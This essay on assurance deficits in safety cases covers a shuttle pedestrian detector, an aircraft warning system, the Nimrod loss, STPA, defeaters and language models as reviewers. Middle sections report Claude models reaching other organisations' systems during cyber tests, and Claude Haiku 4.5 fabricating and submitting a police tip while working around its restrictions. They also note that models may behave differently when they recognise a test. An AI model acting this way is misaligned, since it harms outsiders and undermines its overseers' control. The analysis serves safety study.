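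As a result, a gap in the data can become a design flaw. When the shuttle's engineers used their term-time recordings only as test evidence, the absence of children meant they did not know how the shuttle would behave around children. If they also train the detector on those recordings, it may miss children. Part of the semantic gap between what people intend and what they specify is now in a large collection of images, where it is harder to notice than in a document. The labels can also contradict one another, for example if half the labellers count someone on a mobility scooter as a pedestrian and half count the scooter as a vehicle.

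### A pedestrian detector from requirements to deployment

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is the University of York's method for assuring learned components. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists its six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence for the claim that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. Scoping links the shuttle's detector to the hazard of hitting someone, and a deficit could arise at any later stage.

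In the requirements stage, the engineers turn "the shuttle stops for pedestrians" into something they can measure, such as "the detector finds a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in at least 99% of images". A deficit arises if nobody knows whether a detector that meets this requirement makes the shuttle safe. Habli and colleagues describe requirements for a satellite system that reports wildfires. The system must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument records, locate each to within 200 metres, and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. Fires are a better unit than images for the 95% target because fires can hurt people. But the target still allows all the missed fires to be in the same kind of terrain.

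AMLAS calls for checks that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Images from a motorway camera would have little relevance to the market square. A collection without children is incomplete, and one with 50 children among 100,000 adults is unbalanced. If a labeller overlooks a man half hidden by a market stall, the label is inaccurate, and training will push the network towards overlooking such people too.

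Engineers can check the data for groups they have thought of, but these groups are often too coarse. The data might include many wheelchair users and many people in the rain, but nobody in a wheelchair under a rain cape. Habli and colleagues describe a method that scores each example by how closely it resembles the rest, because the network is more likely to misclassify unusual examples. Engineers then look for features that the low-scoring examples share, and collect or create more examples like them. The method cannot identify kinds of people who are missing from the data entirely.

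The objective that the network is trained to satisfy may leave out something that matters for safety. Habli and colleagues describe a program that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient, but the training objective did not penalise them. The program recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. After the researchers added a penalty for large changes, gave the program information about how much the dose was changing, and retrained it, its figure fell to 8%. The equivalent mistake in the shuttle would be an objective that penalises failing to detect a child just in front of the bumper no more than failing to detect a person on a distant pavement.

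In the verification stage, the engineers test the detector on images that they kept out of training. If they split alternate frames of the same video between the two sets, the test images will be almost copies of the training images, and the test will overstate the detector's accuracy. Even a fair test covers only the conditions in its images. Habli and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers gradually added haze, blur and contrast changes to the images they gave several networks. As the haze thickened, a different network became the most accurate, so a team that had chosen the best detector on clear images might have chosen the wrong one for hazy conditions.

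When the network is deployed in a real shuttle, with its own camera, computer and windscreen, the engineers may not know whether their test results still apply. They face the same uncertainty if the operator later fits a camera that renders colours differently. Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Habli and colleagues point out that an image classifier is difficult to assess while in use because nobody supplies the right answers for comparison.

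A mistake at an early stage can go undetected through all the later stages. If the training and test images both come from the term-time recordings, the detector can pass every test even though it misses children.

### Why 99% of images does not mean 99% of people

Suppose the detector has passed its tests with an accuracy of 99% per image. If only one test image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a program that always answered "no pedestrian" would get the same score. The engineers should therefore count how many pedestrians the detector misses in the images that contain them.

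Suppose it misses the pedestrian in 1% of those. The shuttle takes three images as it approaches someone, and brakes if the detector finds a pedestrian in at least two. If the misses are independent, the probability that the shuttle fails to brake is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400, which is much better than 1 in 100. But the same 1% can arise in other ways:

| How the misses occur | Failures to brake, all pedestrians | Failures to brake, worst-affected pedestrians |
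|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 1% of images of every pedestrian | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| In every image of 1% of pedestrians, and in no others | 1% | 100% |
| In half the images of people on crutches, who are 2% of pedestrians, and in no others | 1% | 50% |

All three detectors find the pedestrian in 99% of images, so a test that reports only this figure cannot distinguish them. The first row is the least realistic because images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same coat and light. A detector that misses someone in one image will probably miss them in the next.

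The problem is harder to detect when it affects a rare group. Suppose 20 of 10,000 test images show someone on crutches. Missing all 20 would lower the detector's overall score by only 0.2 percentage points. If it detected the person in all 20, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate for people on crutches is below about 14%. That bound also assumes the images are independent. If they all came from one video of one man, they would provide little evidence about other people on crutches.

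### An aircraft that warns its pilots

Pai works in the opposite direction, from a safety target for a whole system to a requirement for each image. The system provides emergency braking for aircraft on the ground. A neural network examines images from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. It can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning. The pilots are still the main safeguard, and the warning is a backup in case they are distracted.

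Because of this, an earlier safety assessment classed loss or malfunction of the warning as minor, with a permitted probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Of this, the assessment allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the network misses. Pai halves that figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or 1 in 5,000, because an aircraft passes two signs on an average flight.

The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails to confirm a sign when the network misses it in seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and the 12 results are independent, the probability of this is the sum of the binomial terms from 7 to 12:

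Σ (12 choose *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 7 to 12.

The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the sum to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore meet the limit. Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent samples from a representative set of conditions to check that the measured miss rate is close to the true one.

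The analysis assumes that the camera works, that nothing corrupts the images on their way to the network, and that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign. It leaves out false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Pai also acknowledges that the 12 results are not independent, because the images come from one continuous video. Judging by the paper's figures, they are probably closely related. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 66 metres to stop if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and the brakes slow it at 6 m/s². If the system has to find the sign from 85 metres away, it has about 19 metres in which to do so, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds.

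Suppose one sign in a thousand is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. This raises the miss rate per image by only about 0.1 percentage points, which few tests would detect. But the system now fails to confirm at least one sign in a thousand, five times the limit.

Pai's defence is that the calculation only sets requirements. Engineers who want to show that a network meets them have to use realistic sequences of images and cannot assume independence. The defence is sound if they test whole approaches to signs, because testing single images would not reveal the effect of faded signs. The binomial formula gives designers a reasonable target, but testers still need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to have 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 5,000, by the formula for failure-free miles.

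### Can a learned component have a probability of failure?

Pai assigns a neural network a probability of failure, which aviation engineers do not do for ordinary software. Their guidelines deliberately avoid such probabilities and instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more severe. In standard practice, engineers also assign probabilities only to hardware failures in fault trees, which are diagrams that show how component failures combine into a system failure.

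Pai agrees that the network's errors are systematic. Once training has finished, the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. The randomness comes from the world, which determines the images that reach the network. The probability of failure is then the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(*x*), over every input *x* for which *f*(*x*) is wrong.

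The result depends on the surroundings as much as on the network. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 5% in heavy rain. In a town where 2% of encounters happen in heavy rain, it misses about 0.2% overall. In a town where 20% happen in heavy rain, the same detector misses about 1.1%, more than five times the rate.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects this use of probability, arguing that engineers developed fault trees and similar methods for random hardware failures, while software failures are systematic. In Khlaaf's example, two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. An engineer who knew that this happened in one run out of ten thousand would still have to find and correct the mistake. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety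 through random failures, and thinks the attempt does not help uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures.

Pai's probability is meaningful only if engineers can sample situations in the same proportions as the system will encounter them, those proportions stay roughly the same, nobody retrains the network, and someone can recognise a wrong answer. Pai concedes that engineers may never know the proportions exactly and that the proportions can drift.

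Khlaaf's position has its own requirement, that engineers can find the causes of failures and remove them by changing the design. They can do this if the detector misses children because the training images contain none. But they often cannot trace an individual error to a particular cause, because the network's behaviour depends on the combined effect of millions of numbers, and retraining to correct one error can introduce others. If some errors will remain whatever the engineers do, somebody has to estimate how often they will matter.

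The sepsis program suggests that counting failures and looking for causes can support each other. The researchers counted how often the program made one dangerous recommendation, found a rate of 35%, and changed the training objective as a result. They could do this because they had identified the hazard beforehand. A single error rate for all recommendations would have been much less useful for deciding what to change.

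Whether engineers can measure a failure rate also depends on how low the target rate is. Measurement makes sense for Pai's warning system because engineers could plausibly collect 15,000 approaches to airport signs. For a function whose failure would crash an airliner, the target is about one failure in a billion hours, which is too rare to measure this way. Khlaaf's demand to look for causes is more practical for such a function, even if a true failure rate exists.

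### When the task is not fixed in advance

Pai and Khlaaf both want engineers to describe the conditions in which a learned system will operate. This is difficult even for the pedestrian detector, which has only one task. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can answer medical questions or write software, and an agent built on one can also browse websites, fill in forms and run programs. Khlaaf thinks general-purpose models have too many possible applications for anyone to properly evaluate their risks without a defined range of use.

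Companies put general-purpose AI models into safety-critical products. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) mentions conversational assistants in clinics, and systems that explain an autonomous vehicle's decisions as it drives. It warns that such models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which rely on a specific context.

Habli and colleagues' BIG argument attempts to bring these models into an ordinary safety case. It is balanced (it weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy), integrated (it connects technical claims to social and ethical ones) and grounded (it builds on established safety practice). The argument has four parts. To illustrate them, suppose the shuttle's makers install a language model that answers passengers' questions and passes on their requests to stop.

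The ethical argument, at the top, covers who benefits from the shuttle and who bears the risk. It might have to justify a service that mainly benefits passengers but endangers shoppers in the square. The system argument, below it, covers the whole vehicle and its surroundings and follows the York guidance on autonomous systems. In it, the makers would explain why nobody gets hurt if the language model outputs an instruction for a passenger to step out into traffic. Each purpose-specific model, such as the pedestrian detector, has its own argument, based on AMLAS. The fourth part covers the general-purpose model itself, whatever product it goes into.

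The main claim of this fourth part is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the author argues either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. These controls might include training the model to behave in a trustworthy way, or supervision by another AI system that has earned trust. Habli and colleagues, who adapted this structure from a proposal by Clymer and colleagues, compare some risks of general-purpose models to common-cause failures, because one dangerous capability can affect every product that uses the model.

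Habli and colleagues argue that safety depends on context, so a model should not be called safe or unsafe in isolation. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not, for example, hide its behaviour during tests or undermine supervision. Engineers can then assess the risk of harm once they know how people will use the model. This division of work suits the shuttle's language model, whose makers decide what it is connected to. It suits an agent on the open web less well, because every link the agent follows changes its context, so nobody can describe that context completely.

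The BIG argument helps identify missing parts of a safety case, but it does not supply the evidence for them. Habli and colleagues described research on safety arguments for general-purpose models as early-stage and not yet subject to independent scrutiny. They called for case studies of real systems and listed how to assess confidence in such arguments among the unsolved problems.

### When a model recognises a test

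Most of the evidence about a general-purpose model comes from tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. In these tests, a language model's input often contains signs that the situation is artificial, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, and the model may behave differently because of them. The shuttle's braking test does not have this weakness. A child-sized dummy may mislead the radar, but the radar does not perform better because it is being tested.

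If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, engineers can be 95% confident, by the usual formula, that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations. But this figure does not apply to real work if the model behaves differently whenever a situation resembles a test, and running another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not solve the problem.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases from that year in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet.

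To test whether the models acted as they did only because they had good reason to believe that nothing was real, Anthropic edited one transcript to include clearer signs of a real environment. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely but still took offensive actions. At least in this case, a mistaken belief that nothing was real does not fully explain the behaviour. One edited transcript cannot show how often models recognise tests, or how much their behaviour usually changes when they do.

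Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide evidence. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic is assessing its own product here, but it released a transcript from the incidents so that other researchers could extend the analysis.

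A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced a much higher rate. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately left on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

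These figures do not measure how often the model would do such things for an ordinary user. As with the detector in two towns, a failure rate depends on both the system and the mix of situations it faces, and the institute tested the model on only one demanding hacking exercise. Dividing the four earlier incidents by the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic eventually searched would be equally misleading, because about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

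The search itself also had an assurance deficit. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That selection missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The larger search, of 9.2 million transcripts, found no further cases of similar severity. It relied on automated filters and on Claude itself to review the transcripts, so confidence in the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other copies of Claude.

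### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described further actions by Claude on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these actions much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

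The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tasked with inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none, and then submitted the form.

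Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Each prohibition was sensible, but together they made the test safe only if they covered every harmful thing an agent could do on any page it might reach, just as the argument for the insulin pump depends on whether its hazard list is complete. Because the pages were random, nobody could have checked this page by page. Anthropic has not published a safety case for the test, so calling this an assurance deficit is an interpretation, but the test relied on an untested assumption that the prohibitions were complete.

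A general rule, such as "do nothing that anyone outside the test could notice", would have covered the police form even if nobody had anticipated it. But it would also have ruled out many useful example tasks, and the model would still have had to follow it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. In another case it reports, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Adding prohibitions does little to prevent this kind of failure.

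The false tip did no known harm because it was marked as spam in the police website's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The safeguard was the police's own, and they did not know they were part of a test. Fortune reports that they learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and Bot Mutiny quotes them as calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". If another agency's filter had let a similar message through, an investigator might have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness.

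Engineers can test the shuttle's detector on recorded images without putting anyone at risk. Testing an agent on live websites exposes people who have not agreed to take part, so the test needs its own safety argument. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like the work customers give agents, so the results are weaker evidence of how agents will behave in that work.

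## How are assurance deficits found before they cause harm?

Engineers find assurance deficits by looking for reasons a safety case might be wrong. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was instead written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had reached a hot-air pipe, most likely after overflowing during in-flight refuelling. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, there is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft had failed. The designers had put a possible source of fuel too close to a source of ignition.

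Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, so that engineers would identify such hazards before they caused an accident. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's summary, describes how three organisations shared the work. BAE Systems analysed the hazards but left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It left Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe, both open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

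An open hazard is a deficit that somebody has already found, so in these cases the failure came after the search. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained open, and that the customer had not read the reports carefully. Other deficits were harder to notice because the safety case contained false or misleading entries where the gaps should have been. *MASSC Issue 3* gives several examples:

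| Entry in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area. | The area had neither. |
| The hot-air pipe is in use only while the engines start. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the pipe cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition. |
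| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | Service records showed that this was far too optimistic. |

People who flew or serviced Nimrods could have corrected some of these entries. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

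Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case became a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Thirty years without a fire of this kind would show only, with 95% confidence under the formula for failure-free miles, that the fleet should expect fewer than one such fire every ten years. The refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so the relevant record was about half as long, which raises the limit to about one fire every five years. Both limits assume that conditions stayed the same, but the aircraft were ageing and flying more operations.

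Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, but recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would not begin by assuming safety. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) similarly advises authors who write claims before they have the evidence to get enough critical review to stop the claims from becoming self-fulfilling, and to make their assurance work broad enough to seek counter-evidence. Engineers can look for counter-evidence systematically using three methods.

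### Listing reasons for doubt

In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list the defeaters of a safety case and try to remove each one. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives an example from a small drone. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the mission, and one defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. This defeater is easier to act on than a general worry about the battery, because an engineer can check the monitor against a reliable instrument.

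Defeaters can concern a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The four-line safety case for the driverless shuttle has examples of each:

| Part of the safety case | Defeater | How engineers might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the shuttle reliably stops for pedestrians. | It may not stop for someone lying on the ground. | Test it with dummies lying in different positions. |
| Inference: the shuttle stops for pedestrians, so it is acceptably safe. | Hard braking may throw a standing passenger to the floor. | Require passengers to sit, and check that they do. |
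| Evidence: the shuttle stopped in 1,000 recorded encounters. | The recordings may come from an older version of the software. | Compare the version number in each recording with the current one. |

Sometimes a check confirms the defeater. If the recordings do come from an older version, the engineers must make new ones or show that the changes since then don't affect braking. The checks can also have defeaters, like the earlier doubt about the radar and the dummy. The engineers continue until they have removed the defeaters or can justify accepting those that remain. Some researchers also score confidence by the number of defeaters removed.

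On the Nimrod, this method could have exposed the false entry about fire suppression. An obvious defeater was that the aircraft might not have the system, which somebody could have checked by inspecting one.

The method is less effective when the safety case omits a hazard, because there is no claim about that hazard to question. Engineers can still question whether the hazard list is complete, but "we may have forgotten something" is too vague to check, so they need another way to find missing hazards.

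### Looking for unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with how people and machines control a system. It does not need an existing safety argument. It covers accidents in which every component works as designed, as well as those in which something breaks.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the shuttle moving too close to someone. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For the shuttle, the driving software controls the brakes and motor, a remote operator can tell the software to proceed, and a manager decides whether the service runs that day.

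For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to brake, they might write:

- The software does not brake when a person is in the way.
- It brakes hard on a clear road while a passenger is standing.
- It brakes too late to stop before reaching a child.
- It releases the brakes too soon, while someone is still in front of the shuttle.

Next they work out how each unsafe command could arise. One common cause is an error in the controller's process model, its information about the state of the world. Suppose a child walks in front of the stationary shuttle and crouches to pick up a coin. The child is now below the camera's view, so the software records that the path is clear and releases the brakes. The camera, computer and brakes are all working normally. The makers could fit a sensor at bumper height, or make the shuttle wait until it has detected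 the child on the other side.

STPA covers human controllers in the same way. In Austin in January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo vehicle that a school bus's signals were off. An analyst who included the assistant in the control structure would have had to consider that error and what the vehicle should do if it happened. The error is easier to identify in hindsight, but STPA at least requires someone to examine the assistant's commands.

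The results depend on what the analysts include in the diagram. If they leave out the town's events office, the analysis won't prompt them to ask who tells the shuttle's operator about the carnival.

### Searching for triggering conditions

The car industry's standard ISO 21448 helps engineers organise the search for dangerous conditions in a vehicle's surroundings. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the vehicle's design or restricting its use, but they have to discover the unknown ones before they can reduce them.

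One way to search is to start with a known weakness. Suppose the shuttle's engineers know that strong reflections confuse its camera. They walk the route looking for strong reflections and notice that the polished paving outside the bank reflects the sky after rain. When they test the shuttle there on a wet afternoon, the camera misses people in pale clothes. Wet paving under a bright sky is therefore a triggering condition, and the scenario is now known. The engineers might let the radar apply the brakes without confirmation from the camera, then repeat the test to check that the shuttle stops.

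Engineers can also search for deficits without a particular weakness in mind. A safety driver rides in the shuttle for several weeks while it records every journey. The engineers then examine each moment when the sensors gave conflicting readings, the shuttle braked for no obvious reason, or the driver took over. A sudden stop beside the fountain might reveal that spray looks like a solid object to the lidar, a possibility nobody had considered.

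The engineers can count the triggering conditions they have discovered, but not those that remain. If they find no new ones for a month, there may be few left, or the weather and the crowds may have been the same all month. Driving the same route again under the same conditions adds much less information than driving it under new ones.

### Questioning the context and the list of hazards

All of these searches depend on an accurate description of where and how the shuttle operates. The first two stages of the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues cover this operating context and the hazardous scenarios that can occur in it. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly changed a later stage on verification, so these two are largely the same as in the 2022 version.

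In the first stage, engineers define what the system does by itself, under what conditions, and what scenarios it will meet. In one of the guidance's examples, an office robot delivers parcels but cannot load or unload them, so it relies on a person to load them safely. The shuttle's makers would similarly have to decide who secures a passenger's wheelchair. They would also have to include encounters unrelated to the shuttle's task, such as a football rolling across the square.

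Hawkins and colleagues want people with a range of experience to review the scenarios. Simulations can help make sure the reviewers all picture the same events. The engineers should also compare the scenarios with data from systems already in use and add any missing scenarios.

In the second stage, they break each scenario into steps and mark the points where the system needs information or has to choose what to do. For each choice, they tabulate the combinations of the actual state of the world, the system's "belief state" (what its information indicates) and the available options, and record what would happen in each. In one row of the robot example, the robot has not detected an object in its path and hits it if it continues at the same speed. In another, it detects the object and stops, which could still be hazardous because the robot may be blocking the way.

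The method can therefore reveal hazards in behaviour that looks cautious. In another example, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and the vehicle behind could hit it. The engineers then consider what could make an outcome worse. A robot that bruises an adult might break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could lengthen the robot's stopping distance.

In this method, a hazardous scenario consists of what the system is doing, the relevant state of the world and the system's decision. It leaves out the system's belief state because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause of a dangerous decision. In the guidance's insulin pump example, the pump correctly registers that the patient's blood sugar is rising but does not increase the dose. Engineers who looked only for sensor errors would miss this failure.

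An independent, suitably qualified person can then review the scenarios and the reasoning behind them, and further simulations can test whether the analysis missed any scenarios. The results go into the confidence argument at the assurance claim point beside the hazard list.

The guidance is inconsistent about how complete the result can be. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can exhaustively specify the scenarios for an open environment such as an urban street, but their template includes the claim that the relevant operating scenarios "are completely and correctly identified". The makers of a shuttle that crosses a market square could not support that claim as written. They could more easily defend a claim about how they searched for scenarios, who took part, and why they consider the remaining gap acceptable.

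### A checklist from published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist to make the search less dependent on one analyst's imagination. They looked for defeaters in research published between 2004 and 2024 and added their own safety arguments for small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers, and they sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories.

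One category of defeater is the logical fallacy, such as arguing that a battery must be healthy because it has never had a fault. Similar reasoning was applied to the Nimrod. Contextual defeaters arise when operating conditions differ from those the safety case assumes. For example, a strong wind may drain a drone's battery faster than expected. Evidence validity defeaters are doubts about the quality of the evidence. If a wind-prediction model was trained without data from places with tall buildings, for instance, its predictions for a city centre would be doubtful.

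A reviewer could use these categories to notice that a team has listed many equipment faults but never questioned its test data. The sample of six arguments is small, which Gohar and colleagues attribute to the shortage of published safety cases. They also warn that the categories overlap and that relying on past publications may miss new kinds of risk. They tried the taxonomy on a safety case they were developing for a system that authorises drone flights. This trial can show whether the categories fit a new case, but not whether they help reviewers find more defeaters.

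### Can language models find defeaters?

Reviewing a large safety case takes a lot of work. A safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can do some of the reviewing.

Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases and asked it to find the defeaters. One case covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams, and the other covered the drone battery. Human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%.

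This is a good result for an old model that had only the text of each claim and a short instruction. But it measures how well the model reproduced the analysts' list, so it leaves out any defeaters that both missed. The model also had trouble with unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output did not include that question. The false entries in the Nimrod safety case suggest how much such a mistaken assumption can matter.

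When Gohar and Lutz asked the model for more defeaters for the drone battery, it produced five new ones that they judged feasible. In one, outside interference forces the drone to dodge repeatedly and use more power. The model gave the example of an attack by birds, which does happen. It also made repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, such as defeaters about budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz do not report how many suggestions were useless, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

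The closest thing to a false-alarm rate comes from a different experiment, in which GPT-4 generated 172 defeaters for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports how two reviewers scored each defeater's description of the flaw, its location and the reason for concern. Each reviewer gave the top mark for the reason to about 70% of the defeaters, and almost none scored zero. Most of the rest had reasons that the reviewers considered too generic, which does not make them wrong.

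The two reviewers, however, often disagreed about which defeaters deserved the top mark. They gave the same score for the reason to 103 of the 172 defeaters (60%). Two people who each gave the top mark to a random 70% would agree on about 58%. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether any particular defeater is worth an engineer's time.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to reduce this subjectivity by training a program to score defeaters, mainly on examples where the reviewers had agreed. They report an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1, but on the disputed examples the program's agreement with either reviewer about flaws and reasons ranged from slightly worse than chance to fair. Even perfect agreement would show only that the program could imitate the reviewers, and somebody would still have to investigate a defeater to find out whether it is sound.

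Yu and colleagues asked four models to review safety cases directly. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Current models are much more capable than any in these experiments, so they may well find more defeaters and raise fewer false alarms. But their performance will remain hard to measure while expert reviewers disagree about what counts as a good defeater.

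### When nobody understands the documents

More automated reviewing could also leave people knowing less about the system. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that automation can produce more documents, faster and with greater apparent consistency, while the people responsible understand less about the system and its risks. Part of the problem is the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something complex until they have to explain it step by step. A reviewer may mistake the clarity of a fluent, well-organised safety case for their own understanding.

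Bloomfield proposes that each person involved in a decision write a statement of what they understand, which others can challenge. The safety case would also have to explain why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. The argument is plausible, but there is still little evidence about how automation affects safety engineers. Bloomfield draws on research into AI-assisted programming and acknowledges that programming is a different kind of work.

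The Nimrod case supports part of the argument, because BAE Systems produced large reports without a language model and QinetiQ approved them without reading them. QinetiQ might also have failed to read 200 well-written defeaters if a model had added them.

The effect probably depends on how engineers use the model. If it writes both the safety case and the defeaters, the engineers don't have to think about either. They may learn something about their system if they list defeaters themselves first and then have to answer any the model adds. Starting with their own list also makes the model's suggestions less likely to limit what they consider.

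### Why no list can show that it is complete

Every search has a starting point that limits what it can find. Eliminative argumentation starts with the claims in the safety case, STPA starts with the control structure, and the search for triggering conditions often starts with weaknesses that engineers already know about. Engineers can't show that the resulting list of deficits is complete, because they have no complete list to compare it with.

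They can sometimes estimate how much they have missed by letting two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards for the shuttle, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it found hazards in general at the same rate, its 20 are 80% of the total, which would be

20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

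The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally hard to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold, since Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately but often made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. If both of the shuttle's teams consist of sighted engineers, they may overlook the same dangers to blind pedestrians. Their lists would then overlap heavily, and the estimate would be too low.

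Reviewers with different experience are therefore more useful than a second team similar to the first. The engineers from out of town don't know about the carnival, but almost any resident could tell them. A bus driver knows where passengers run to catch a departing bus, and a wheelchair user may notice that the ramp blocks the shuttle's side sensor.

Reviewers also need time to investigate and the authority to withhold approval. QinetiQ was a separate organisation from BAE Systems, but this helped little because QinetiQ had not read the reports. Paperwork would be less likely to satisfy an assessor who has to inspect a vehicle, question its operators and explain the main hazards without notes.

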